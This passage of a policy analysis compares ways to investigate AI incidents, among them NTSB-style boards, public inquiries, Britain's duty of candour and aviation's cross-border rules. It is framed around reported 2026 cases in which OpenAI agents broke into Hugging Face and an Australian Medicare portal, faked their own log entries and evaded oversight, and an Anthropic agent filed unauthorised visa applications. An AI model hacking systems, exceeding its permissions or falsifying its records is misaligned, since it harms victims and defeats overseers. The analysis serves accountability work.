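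American transport law offers a partial solution. No part of a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages", according to the statute published by govinfo. eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* defines the banned report as the one containing the board's own conclusions, including the probable cause of the accident. In one helicopter case, a federal court applied the ban strictly, throwing out both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's opinion that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

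But the regulations published by GPO (2014) let plaintiffs use the investigators' separate factual reports. If the same rule had applied to the Hugging Face attack, a plaintiff could have used a factual report on the alert of 27 June and the staff's response, but not the investigators' conclusion about whether that response helped cause the breach. The rule does not stop people from suing, and its wording does not cover criminal trials.

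A public inquiry often says who was at fault, as Lord Cullen did after Piper Alpha and Catherine Holmes did over Robodebt. English civil courts generally don't accept an inquiry's conclusions as proof, but lawyers can use the documents it publishes to build their own case.

People who favour investigations without blame argue that such investigations produce better information. For example, an engineer who dismissed an alert might explain that the monitoring tool had raised hundreds of false alarms that month, which would be useful for other developers to know. If she expected an inquiry to blame her, she might say only that she had followed procedure.

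The case for naming those at fault is that some failures are not honest mistakes. If executives knew a test was unsafe and continued it to release a model sooner, a report about weaknesses in the company's "processes" would leave out their responsibility. People who lost relatives could also reasonably object if an inquiry knew who made the decision and would not tell them.

The value of public blame depends largely on whether failures more often come from honest mistakes or from risks that people knowingly accepted. A pilot usually shares the danger with the passengers, and so has a strong reason to avoid a crash. An AI company can earn money from a risky release while strangers bear most of the harm, so public blame may do more good in AI than in aviation. An inquiry could reasonably name executives who hid a risk or knowingly accepted one, and leave out the names of junior staff who made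 honest mistakes. Safe harbours, which would protect companies that report incidents promptly, could also encourage candour.

### Britain's duty of candour

Britain is trying to get more candour by making it a legal duty under the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law after the 1989 football stadium disaster in which 97 people died. Police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. The House of Commons unanimously approved the bill on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute over whether it should cover the intelligence services (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The bill covers them, through a secure process for sensitive information.

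The bill was still in the House of Lords on 26 November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). Weightmans' *Hillsborough Law* had suggested that it could become law in late 2026 or early 2027.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version of the bill that left the Commons in July, which would require public bodies and officials to tell an inquiry if they had relevant information, without waiting to be asked. Once the inquiry directed them to help, they would also have to point out especially important evidence and correct any omissions. Anyone who broke the duty in order to impede an inquiry, or in some cases did so recklessly, could go to prison for up to two years.

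These duties would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where the outside researchers had to work out that OpenAI's first batch of logs was incomplete. Under a duty of candour, a company that realised its logs were incomplete would have to say so.

The duty would cover private companies that had health and safety responsibilities in connection with the incident, or whose service to a public body, under a direct contract, had a significant impact on the public. The ministry gives the example of a company that supplies faulty software to a public authority, as in the Post Office scandal.

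The duty could therefore cover an AI developer if it sold a model directly to a British government department and the model harmed the people who relied on it. The duty might not apply if the department bought the same model through another company. It probably would not have applied to a breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, where OpenAI's agent came from outside the agency and was not providing it with a service. Parliament could close both gaps by extending the duty to any developer whose model was involved in an incident under investigation.

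Even then, the duty would not end the conflict with criminal law, because the bill keeps existing exemptions for privileged information and so would not force an individual to answer an incriminating question. The duty would also be difficult to enforce against people who stayed abroad.

### Who should take evidence first?

Suppose, as before, that a San Francisco company's AI agents attack an Australian hospital's computers and patients die as a result. Australia sets up a royal commission, the police suspect a crime, and the patients' families sue in California.

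If prosecutors charge an engineer before the commission questions her, she can refuse to discuss the offence. If the commission questions her first and prosecutors see her answers, her lawyers may argue that she can't have a fair trial. In 2014 Australia's High Court ordered a new trial for two people because prosecutors had seen testimony that a state crime commission had forced the pair to give.

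Keeping a transcript from prosecutors may not be enough to protect a later trial if the hearing is public. In 1987 the US Congress made Oliver North, a former White House aide, testify about secret arms sales to Iran, after promising that prosecutors would not use his answers. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside, partly because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Australian law gives such testimony less protection than American law does, but police should still record what other witnesses remember before a suspect testifies in public.

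The following order would reduce these problems. It assumes a nine-month commission.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the commission opens | Police or a regulator | Order the company and hospital to keep their records, and make a verified copy for everyone to use |
| Months 1 to 3 | Police | Interview witnesses and suspects, and request staff messages from the United States |
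| Months 1 to 3 | Commission | Examine the agent logs and hospital records, and hear from patients and technical experts in public |
| Months 4 to 6 | Commission | Question the company's staff, hearing suspects in private and keeping their answers from prosecutors |
| After month 6 | Prosecutors | Decide on charges from evidence gathered independently of the suspects' answers |
| Months 7 to 9 | Commission | Publish the report, holding back any part that could prejudice a trial |

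The families should sue early to avoid missing a deadline, and start by asking the California court for the company's documents. The US Constitution would allow employees at risk of prosecution to refuse to answer questions in the lawsuit, so the families might get more from them after the criminal case ends. The damages trial would also be easier after the commission publishes its evidence.

No one could impose this timetable on all three. The Californian judge would set a separate schedule, and the police might need years to decide on charges, as they have after Grenfell. In Britain, the *Inquiries Act 2005* allows a minister to suspend an inquiry while other investigations or court cases finish. Suspending an AI inquiry completely would usually be a mistake, because the answers to most questions about the model would not incriminate anyone. The commission could keep asking those questions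 and postpone only the ones for suspects.

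## Would a permanent investigation body do better than a one-off inquiry?

American authorities have legal power over OpenAI and Anthropic that a British or Australian inquiry lacks. By October 2026 a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a White House task force were asking questions about AI companies' conduct, but none of them has the job of finding out why an AI system failed. Several proposals would give that job to a permanent body, often modelled on the NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents.

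### Who can already investigate in the United States

On 30 July, the week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups wrote to the Trump administration. MeriTalk reported that the coalition wanted officials to work with independent auditors to establish how the breach had happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent another. A day later, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a congressional investigation. The administration does not appear to have opened an investigation, and the public instead got the METR and Redwood review on OpenAI's terms.

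Senate committees and subcommittees can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or produce documents, and can seek enforcement if a company refuses. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, started with a letter. He sent Sam Altman 16 questions on 9 September and requested answers and documents by 1 October. According to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), he asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw evidence of rogue activity. He also asked for every past case in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

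These were good questions, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to pursue some of them. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that their review did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. But no answers from OpenAI appear to be public, and there is no sign that Hawley has issued a subpoena. In October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill that would punish some failures without explaining them. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

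House members had already asked OpenAI to hand over internal logs of the breach by 24 August. The company provided only some of them, a week late, Mother Jones reported. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told Altman that "six days of supervised access is not public release". As a member of the minority party, Casar could not issue a subpoena himself.

The FTC can also compel documents and testimony and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the FTC mainly enforces consumer protection and competition law. It might ask whether OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards, but it would have little reason to test whether a particular training run had taught agents to cheat. It usually keeps investigations confidential, and it can close one without publishing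 what it learned.

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It reports to him and his chief of staff, and its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the force will examine how companies report incidents and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

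Clayton has said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). The task force has no subpoena power of its own, but companies listen to it. Clayton said that after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. Hoefer reports that the task force, at its first formal meeting, put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. The task force is also supposed to keep America ahead in AI, which could make it reluctant to publish findings that might slow an American company down.

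Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, so prosecutors may look at it too. The Department of Justice announced an AI task force on 5 November to organise its cases and prevent conflicts between its offices. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force as strongly focused on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. If prosecutors decide that nobody at OpenAI committed a crime, they can close the case without telling other developers what went wrong.

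### What companies have to report

An investigator also has to know that a failure has happened. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Most of the definition covers incidents that involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

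*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reported that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The officials' view is easy to understand for the categories based on harm, since nobody was hurt. It is more debatable for the deception category, because some agents had faked entries in their own logs. But the fakes were small trials, and a regulator would have to show that they pointed to a greater risk of catastrophe.

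OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

Three bills in Congress would create federal duties to report, each with a different threshold:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Department of Commerce decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks. Their developers would have seven days from discovery to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the gravest incidents within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.
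- The AI Kill Switch Act would cover companies that earn at least US$500 million a year from AI, and generally models that took at least US$100 million in computing to develop. Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* gives a maximum penalty of US$20 million a day.
- The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever its income, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

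Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI has said it wants mandatory national rules that include incident reporting (Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*), so incident reporting may be the easiest part to agree on.

If the Medicare breach had been reportable under the seven-day limit, OpenAI would have had to tell the Department of Commerce by about 19 August. But the bill's sponsors intended the reports for American officials, and nothing in the published summary would require those officials to tell the Australian government.

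GovAI wants reporting rules extended to cover near misses as well as incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, where both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches began. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and agents would be easier to trace to the company running them. That would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it had found an intruder's traces but did not know who was responsible. GovAI also recommends a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

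The brief's other two recommendations concern what happens after a report. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would require an independent investigation. Developers would have to plan their fixes, and someone would check that they made them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. That leaves the question of who would investigate.

### How the NTSB works

The NTSB is separate from the agencies that regulate transport, so it can criticise them as well as the companies involved. The president appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. It employs engineers, pilots and other specialists who work on accidents all the time.

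When a plane crashes in the United States, the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately and protect the wreckage and records until investigators take over. An on-call team usually leaves for the site within hours. Its members divide into groups for subjects such as engines, structures, weather and human performance. They can enter premises, take records, test parts and question people. If someone refuses, the board can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

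The board doesn't have an expert on every aircraft, so it invites organisations to join an investigation as "parties". After an airliner crash, these might include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. Parties supply people who know the equipment, and they see the facts as investigators collect them. They can't send lawyers or insurers. They take no part in the board's analysis, but they can submit their own.

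A preliminary report usually appears within about a month. Investigators then spend a year or more on tests and interviews, sometimes with a public hearing, and publish their factual reports. At the end, the board's members vote in public on the probable cause and recommendations. The board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days. The board can also issue urgent recommendations before the final report.

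The National Transportation Safety Board has already used this method on a machine-learning system. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's records showed that its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The software was not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly and not supervising its drivers well enough.

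That investigation took 20 months, longer than the Robodebt commission, but its preliminary report came out in May 2018, about ten weeks after the crash. The software's successive classifications were easier to interpret than an AI agent's written reasoning.

If a similar body had existed in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to notify it by 20 July, when staff found the Hugging Face credentials. Investigators could have arrived the next day with authority to order copies of the agents' message board, the weights and the training records. One group might have studied the logs while another examined the alerts from June. A preliminary report a month later would have appeared only shortly before the reports from OpenAI, METR and Redwood, but the investigators could have chosen their own questions, including the ones OpenAI had excluded.

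### Proposals for an AI investigator

In a September Guardian article, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal agency to investigate serious AI incidents. It could compel documents and testimony, would have the staff to examine the systems involved, and could work with outside experts such as METR. They complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes much of their article.

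Arnold and Llerena try to anticipate a developer's objections. An investigation would open only on "clear triggers" and would be limited to the incident that started it. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations of the same facts at once. In the passages Common Dreams quotes, they don't say what the triggers should be, which is the hardest part to write.

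Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more detailed plan later that month. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would copy the NTSB's membership rules, with five members serving five-year terms and no more than three from one party. Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the board could issue subpoenas and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce but operate separately from regulatory enforcement, and would not assign legal fault.

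Markey's board would publish its findings and recommendations. It would also study near misses, weaknesses that affect several sectors or types of technology, and failures by regulators. According to ExecutiveGov, organisations and individuals could report near misses voluntarily and anonymously.

An alternative bill published by Senator Warner's office (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days. The secretary and the heads of two federal agencies, NIST and CISA, would each choose some of its members, so the board would be much closer to the executive branch than Markey's. On 18 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board. Support from both parties may give the idea a better chance than Markey's bill had alone.

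Industry has proposed a voluntary scheme. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would analyse them, notify affected organisations and publish practical advice. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) emphasises learning over blame and says no single vendor would control the findings. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

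The Linux Foundation cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. That system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane crashed.

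NASA has run the reporting system since 1976 because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the aviation regulator. The regulator agreed to waive penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. SAFE has no regulator that can make a similar promise, so a company's lawyers might advise against reporting anything serious. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* argues that voluntary industry schemes are no substitute for government action. SAFE could still help with small incidents that no government would have time to investigate, but a company could choose not to report its most embarrassing failure.

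### Boards that governments have already tried

Until January 2025, the United States had a permanent board, the Cyber Safety Review Board, that reviewed serious cyber incidents. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after hackers reached several federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies, and it had no power to compel evidence.

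The board's best-known investigation was into a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's digital signing keys and used it to read email at the State Department and other organisations. The board opened its review that August and published its report the following April, concluding that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

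The board also pressed Microsoft about a misleading public account of the cause. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. By November it had told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. How the hackers got the key remained unknown. The review produced a useful result in under eight months, but Microsoft cooperated, and it had good reason to as one of the federal government's largest software suppliers.

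The Cyber Safety Review Board had no statute to protect it. The Department of Homeland Security's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) had proposed one, but Congress did not pass it. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board's members had been investigating how Chinese hackers got into American telephone companies, and they never published a report.

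Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 created the Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines serious incidents after they are over, without assigning blame. A minister, the national cyber security coordinator, an affected organisation or a board member can refer an incident, and the minister must approve the terms of reference. If an organisation refuses a voluntary request for documents, the chair can demand them, and refusing again carries a civil penalty. Published accounts of the government's response to the Medicare breach describe the rapid review and the planned regulator, but do not indicate that the board took up the case.

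Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles, to reduce risk rather than establish blame. They can gather evidence and enter premises. They could not investigate a language model that attacked a hospital, but the Act shows that Parliament will accept a permanent investigator for a technology that has not yet caused a disaster in Britain.

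| Body or proposal | Trigger | Power to compel | Independence | Publication | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | A plane crash or other serious transport accident | Subpoenas | Fixed terms and a limit on members from one party | Preliminary, factual and final reports | Cooperation under aviation treaties |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board (until 2025) | A significant cyber incident | None | Sat inside a government department | Public reports | None |
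| Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board | A serious or novel cyber incident, after a referral | Documents only | Minister approves the terms | Public report without sensitive details | Very little |
| UK automated-vehicle inspectors | An incident involving an authorised vehicle on a British road | Evidence and entry to premises | Transport secretary appoints them | Safety findings without blame | Little, but developers need authorisation |
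| Arnold and Llerena's agency | A serious AI incident that meets triggers set by Congress | Documents and testimony | Not specified | Findings, with some confidential information protected | Strong over US developers |
| Markey's board | A major cyber incident or near miss | Subpoenas | Same rules as the NTSB | Findings and recommendations | Strong over US developers |
| SAFE | A voluntary report | None | Run by industry, with a promise of neutral governance | General advice; individual reports stay confidential | Wherever a company volunteers |

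### Would they have investigated the three cases?

| Scheme | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's reporting law | No, according to state officials | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | Probably not, since no model escaped control |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, as an attempt to evade oversight | Possibly | Probably not |
| Arnold and Llerena's agency | Yes | Only if harm abroad counts | Only if the triggers go beyond agents |
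| Markey's board | Possibly | Probably not, since the system was Australian | No, since there was no cyber incident |
| Australia's board | Probably not, without a stronger Australian connection | Probably, after a referral | No |
| SAFE | If a company reported it | If a company reported it | Probably not |

Markey introduced his bill in response to breaches like the one at Hugging Face, but it might not cover that breach. Johnson describes the trigger as hacks that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov describes it more broadly, as major incidents in federal civilian systems and in other systems, "particularly those supporting critical infrastructure". Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is not a federal agency, and its lawyers or OpenAI's could argue about whether it counts as critical infrastructure. The board could perhaps investigate the breach as a near miss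 for something worse.

A law written around hacking could easily miss a case like Anthropic's visa applications. The agent did something nobody had authorised on a real government website, but it didn't break into anything. The federal department that owned the site said nobody had compromised its systems, and it processed none of the applications.

A better trigger would depend on what the AI system did. The federal guidance already comes close. Hoefer notes that its definition counts a control incident even if nobody outside the developer is affected. This definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident, and probably the Medicare breach and the visa applications. An American board with this trigger could also investigate when the victim was abroad, if Congress allowed it to, and it could obtain the agent's log, which Australia has had to do without.

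But even this trigger would leave out Tumbler Ridge, because no agent escaped there. Many people who commit violent crimes will have used a chatbot at some point, so an investigator required to examine every such case would soon have no time for other work. The law could instead let the board choose to investigate a death if a developer's systems had flagged the person responsible beforehand or if transcripts suggested that the model had encouraged the act. A board with this power would probably have chosen to investigate Tumbler Ridge, and could have asked for the transcripts and the records of OpenAI's argument over whether to call the police.

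### The same disaster, investigated both ways

Both a temporary and a permanent body investigated the Deepwater Horizon blowout. President Obama's temporary commission had no subpoena power and reported in January 2011, less than nine months after the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board, a small permanent agency designed much like the NTSB, had subpoena power but did not finish until April 2016.

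Much of the delay came from a legal dispute. Transocean, which owned the rig, refused to comply with some of the board's subpoenas, arguing that the law gave the board no authority over an accident on a mobile offshore rig. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2014. An AI developer might make a similar argument if a law didn't say whether it covered unreleased models or incidents abroad, and the dispute could delay an investigation by years.

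The permanent board did learn more about one important part of the failure, the blowout preventer, which was supposed to seal the well in an emergency. It found that the drill pipe had buckled inside the device, and that the same thing could happen on other rigs. The temporary commission had reported before engineers finished examining the device in detail, and it then closed down. This is the best argument for a permanent body in AI, where it might take several years of research to explain a failure, because the body would still exist to reopen the case when better methods arrived.

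### Objections

OpenAI would face a new board on top of the FTC, the Department of Justice, congressional committees, state attorneys general and dozens of private lawsuits, and its engineers might spend more time answering subpoenas than fixing the fault. The NTSB deals with this kind of overlap by taking priority over other federal agencies, though the FBI normally leads if an accident appears to be a deliberate crime. Congress could give an AI board the same priority and have it collect the logs for all these investigations and lawsuits. The Department of Justice's task force can't do this because it coordinates only the department's own work.

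A permanent body need not be expensive. The Chemical Safety Board has spent about US$14 million in a typical recent year, so the average British inquiry over the last decade cost about as much as six years of the board's work. An AI investigation body would have to hire AI specialists, who earn much more than chemical engineers, and would need money for computing, but one investigator could work on several incidents each year.

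Political appointments are a more serious problem. Fixed terms are supposed to protect NTSB members, and the law allows a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But in May 2025, Trump dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, long before his term was due to end. A president who wanted an AI company's support, or who thought warnings about AI were a hoax, could appoint members who would rarely open an investigation.

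A public inquiry is also exposed to politics, because the minister sets its terms after learning which failure it will examine and may know that the findings will be embarrassing. Congress would write a permanent board's rules before the next incident, without knowing which company or department they would hurt. A few safeguards would help more than limiting how many members can come from one party. The law could require an investigation whenever an incident met the main trigger, let career staff order evidence to be preserved without waiting for a vote, and make members publish their reasons for closing a case early.

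Any board would also depend on the industry for expertise. The NTSB's party system has this weakness, and a RAND study in 2000 warned that companies facing lawsuits over a crash had a strong interest in steering the investigation. An airliner crash usually involves an airline, a manufacturer and a union that can contradict one another, but an AI developer might be the only party that understood its agents. The board could invite the victim and any outside testers or cloud companies involved to join the investigation.

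The NTSB can also remove a party from an investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash after the company published its own view of the cause before investigators had checked it (Tesla said it had chosen to leave). METR had no comparable sanction against OpenAI. An AI board would be in a stronger position than METR because a company it expelled would still have to answer its subpoenas. The board would also need enough permanent staff to challenge what the company's engineers told them, and rules to stop those staff from negotiating a job with a company they were investigating.

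The last objection is that a permanent board gives the public a smaller role. At a British inquiry, bereaved families can have lawyers who suggest questions and sometimes ask them, and the public can watch executives answer. The NTSB holds public hearings in only a few cases and does not let families or their lawyers join an investigation as parties. Its members debate the cause in public at the end, but by then the staff have done most of the questioning in private.

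A board that avoids assigning blame can still criticize a company bluntly, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with Microsoft. Such a board is less suited to a case like Robodebt. Engineers would have needed only a few days to establish that income averaging produced false debts, but it took a royal commission to establish who knew about the problem and who hid it.

For most AI failures, a permanent board seems the better first investigator because it could secure the evidence within days and would already employ people able to interpret it. Governments could reserve public inquiries for failures that killed people or exposed misconduct by ministers or executives. An inquiry could then start from the board's factual reports, much as Sir Wyn Williams started from a judge's findings about Horizon, and use its hearings to examine who had accepted the risk.

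## Could several countries investigate one AI failure together?

A permanent American investigator could obtain an agent's log, but the people the agent had harmed might live in Australia, and their government might want to take part in the investigation as well as receive the report. Aviation has had rules for a similar problem since the 1950s, because crashes often happen outside the country where the aircraft was built.

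### The rule for air crashes

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Article 26 requires a country to hold an inquiry into certain accidents on its territory, and Annex 13 implements that duty, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopted the first version of the annex in 1951. The current rules are in ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024).

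The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It can delegate all or part of the work to another country, or to a regional organisation, if both sides agree. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and where its operator is based, each have a right to send an "accredited representative", who can bring advisers. The country of design can choose advisers proposed by the manufacturer, so the company's engineers can take part under an official's supervision.

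These representatives can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes. In return, they must share any relevant information they have and say nothing publicly about the findings without the lead country's consent. Any other country must also supply relevant information if the lead country asks for it. A country whose citizens died has weaker rights. Its expert can visit the scene and see facts that the lead country has approved for publication, but has no right to join the analysis.

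The lead country sends a draft report to the countries taking part, which normally have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The lead country must then either change the report to reflect their comments or, if the commenting countries wish, attach the comments to it. It should publish the report within a year if possible, and otherwise must issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent more accidents, so it stays separate from any proceedings about blame.

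ICAO can't force a slow government to publish, but in 2019 it amended the annex to give the other participants a way around the delay, according to an ICAO working paper. They can ask the lead country for permission to release safety information themselves. The lead country can refuse, but if it doesn't reply within 30 days, they can go ahead.

### Two crashes and one piece of software

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Indonesia led the first investigation and Ethiopia led the second. The United States took part in both because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft there.

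The two investigations soon focused on flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

Indonesia published its final report in October 2019, just under a year after the crash. It found that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, had let MCAS depend on a single sensor, and had not described the software in the pilots' manuals. It also blamed a badly calibrated sensor and the airline's maintenance and reporting. A different crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, but they left important details out of their own report.

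Ethiopia did not publish its final report until December 2022. Its investigators attributed the crash to MCAS and said the software's commands had made the aircraft impossible to recover.

The Americans examined how Boeing had assessed the software's safety when it designed the aircraft, which the other two countries would have struggled to do alone. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope when a failed sensor set off several alarms at once. In September 2019, before either final report was published, the NTSB sent seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had approved the design.

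Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to a fourth country, France, because it did not have the equipment to read them. France's accident investigators, the BEA, were therefore the first to read the most important data, outside both Ethiopia and Boeing's home country.

Cooperation broke down over Ethiopia's report on the 737 MAX crash. On 27 December 2022 the NTSB (2022) published its own comments because Ethiopia had failed to include them, a step the NTSB called unusual. Reuters' *U.S. safety experts dispute aspects of Ethiopia 737-MAX air crash findings* (2022) said the report did contain dissenting American comments, possibly because the report linked to an earlier version of them.

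The NTSB accepted that MCAS had contributed but not that it alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable. It thought the crew's response, their handling of engine thrust and the airline's training had also contributed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. In January the NTSB (2023) published further objections, including to material Ethiopia had added without letting the Americans review it. Ethiopia traced the faulty sensor to electrical problems, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit it.

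Neither government was neutral, since Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is an American company. Each put more weight than the other on causes outside its own country. French investigators also questioned the Ethiopian findings, Key.Aero reported, and France had little commercial reason to protect Boeing because it is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. That makes the American criticism more persuasive, though it does not excuse the software.

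The rule gave the Americans enough access to write a detailed dissent, which anyone can now compare with the official report, but it didn't guarantee agreement or even a complete report. It also didn't prevent the second crash, which happened while Indonesia was still investigating the first. An investigator in one country can find a fault but can't make another country's regulator act on it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying until 13 March 2019, after China and the European Union had grounded it.

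### The Medicare breach under the same rule

The table applies the aviation roles to the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026.

| Role | Aviation equivalent | Country in the Medicare breach | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of harm | Country where the aircraft crashed | Australia | Leads, and supplies the portal's server records |
| State of the developer | Countries of design and manufacture | United States | Model and training records, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers |
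| State of the operator | Country of the airline | United States, because OpenAI ran the agent itself | The agent's instructions and log |
| State hosting the computers | No close equivalent | Unclear from published accounts | Records and network data stored there |

One country had two of these roles only because this was an internal agent. If a bank in Singapore had been running OpenAI's model, Singapore would have been the state of the operator. The bank would have known what it told the agent to do and OpenAI would have had the weights, so investigators would have needed cooperation from both countries.

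Under Annex 13, if the country where a serious incident happened is unaware of it, the country that registered or operated the aircraft must send the notification. The annex also forbids delaying a notification because some details are missing. Jason Kwon told Australian politicians that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, which is the delay this rule is meant to prevent. But the duty to notify falls on governments, so the United States would first have had to require OpenAI to report the breach to an American agency, which would then have alerted the Australian government.

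Australia could next have asked for the agent's log and instructions, and OpenAI's engineers could have helped Australian investigators understand them. In return, an American representative would have seen the portal's records. Australia could have delegated the examination of OpenAI's training to American investigators while keeping responsibility for the report. The United States would have had a month or two to comment on a draft, and could have passed on OpenAI's objections. Australians would have had a finding, checked by someone other than OpenAI, about patient records.

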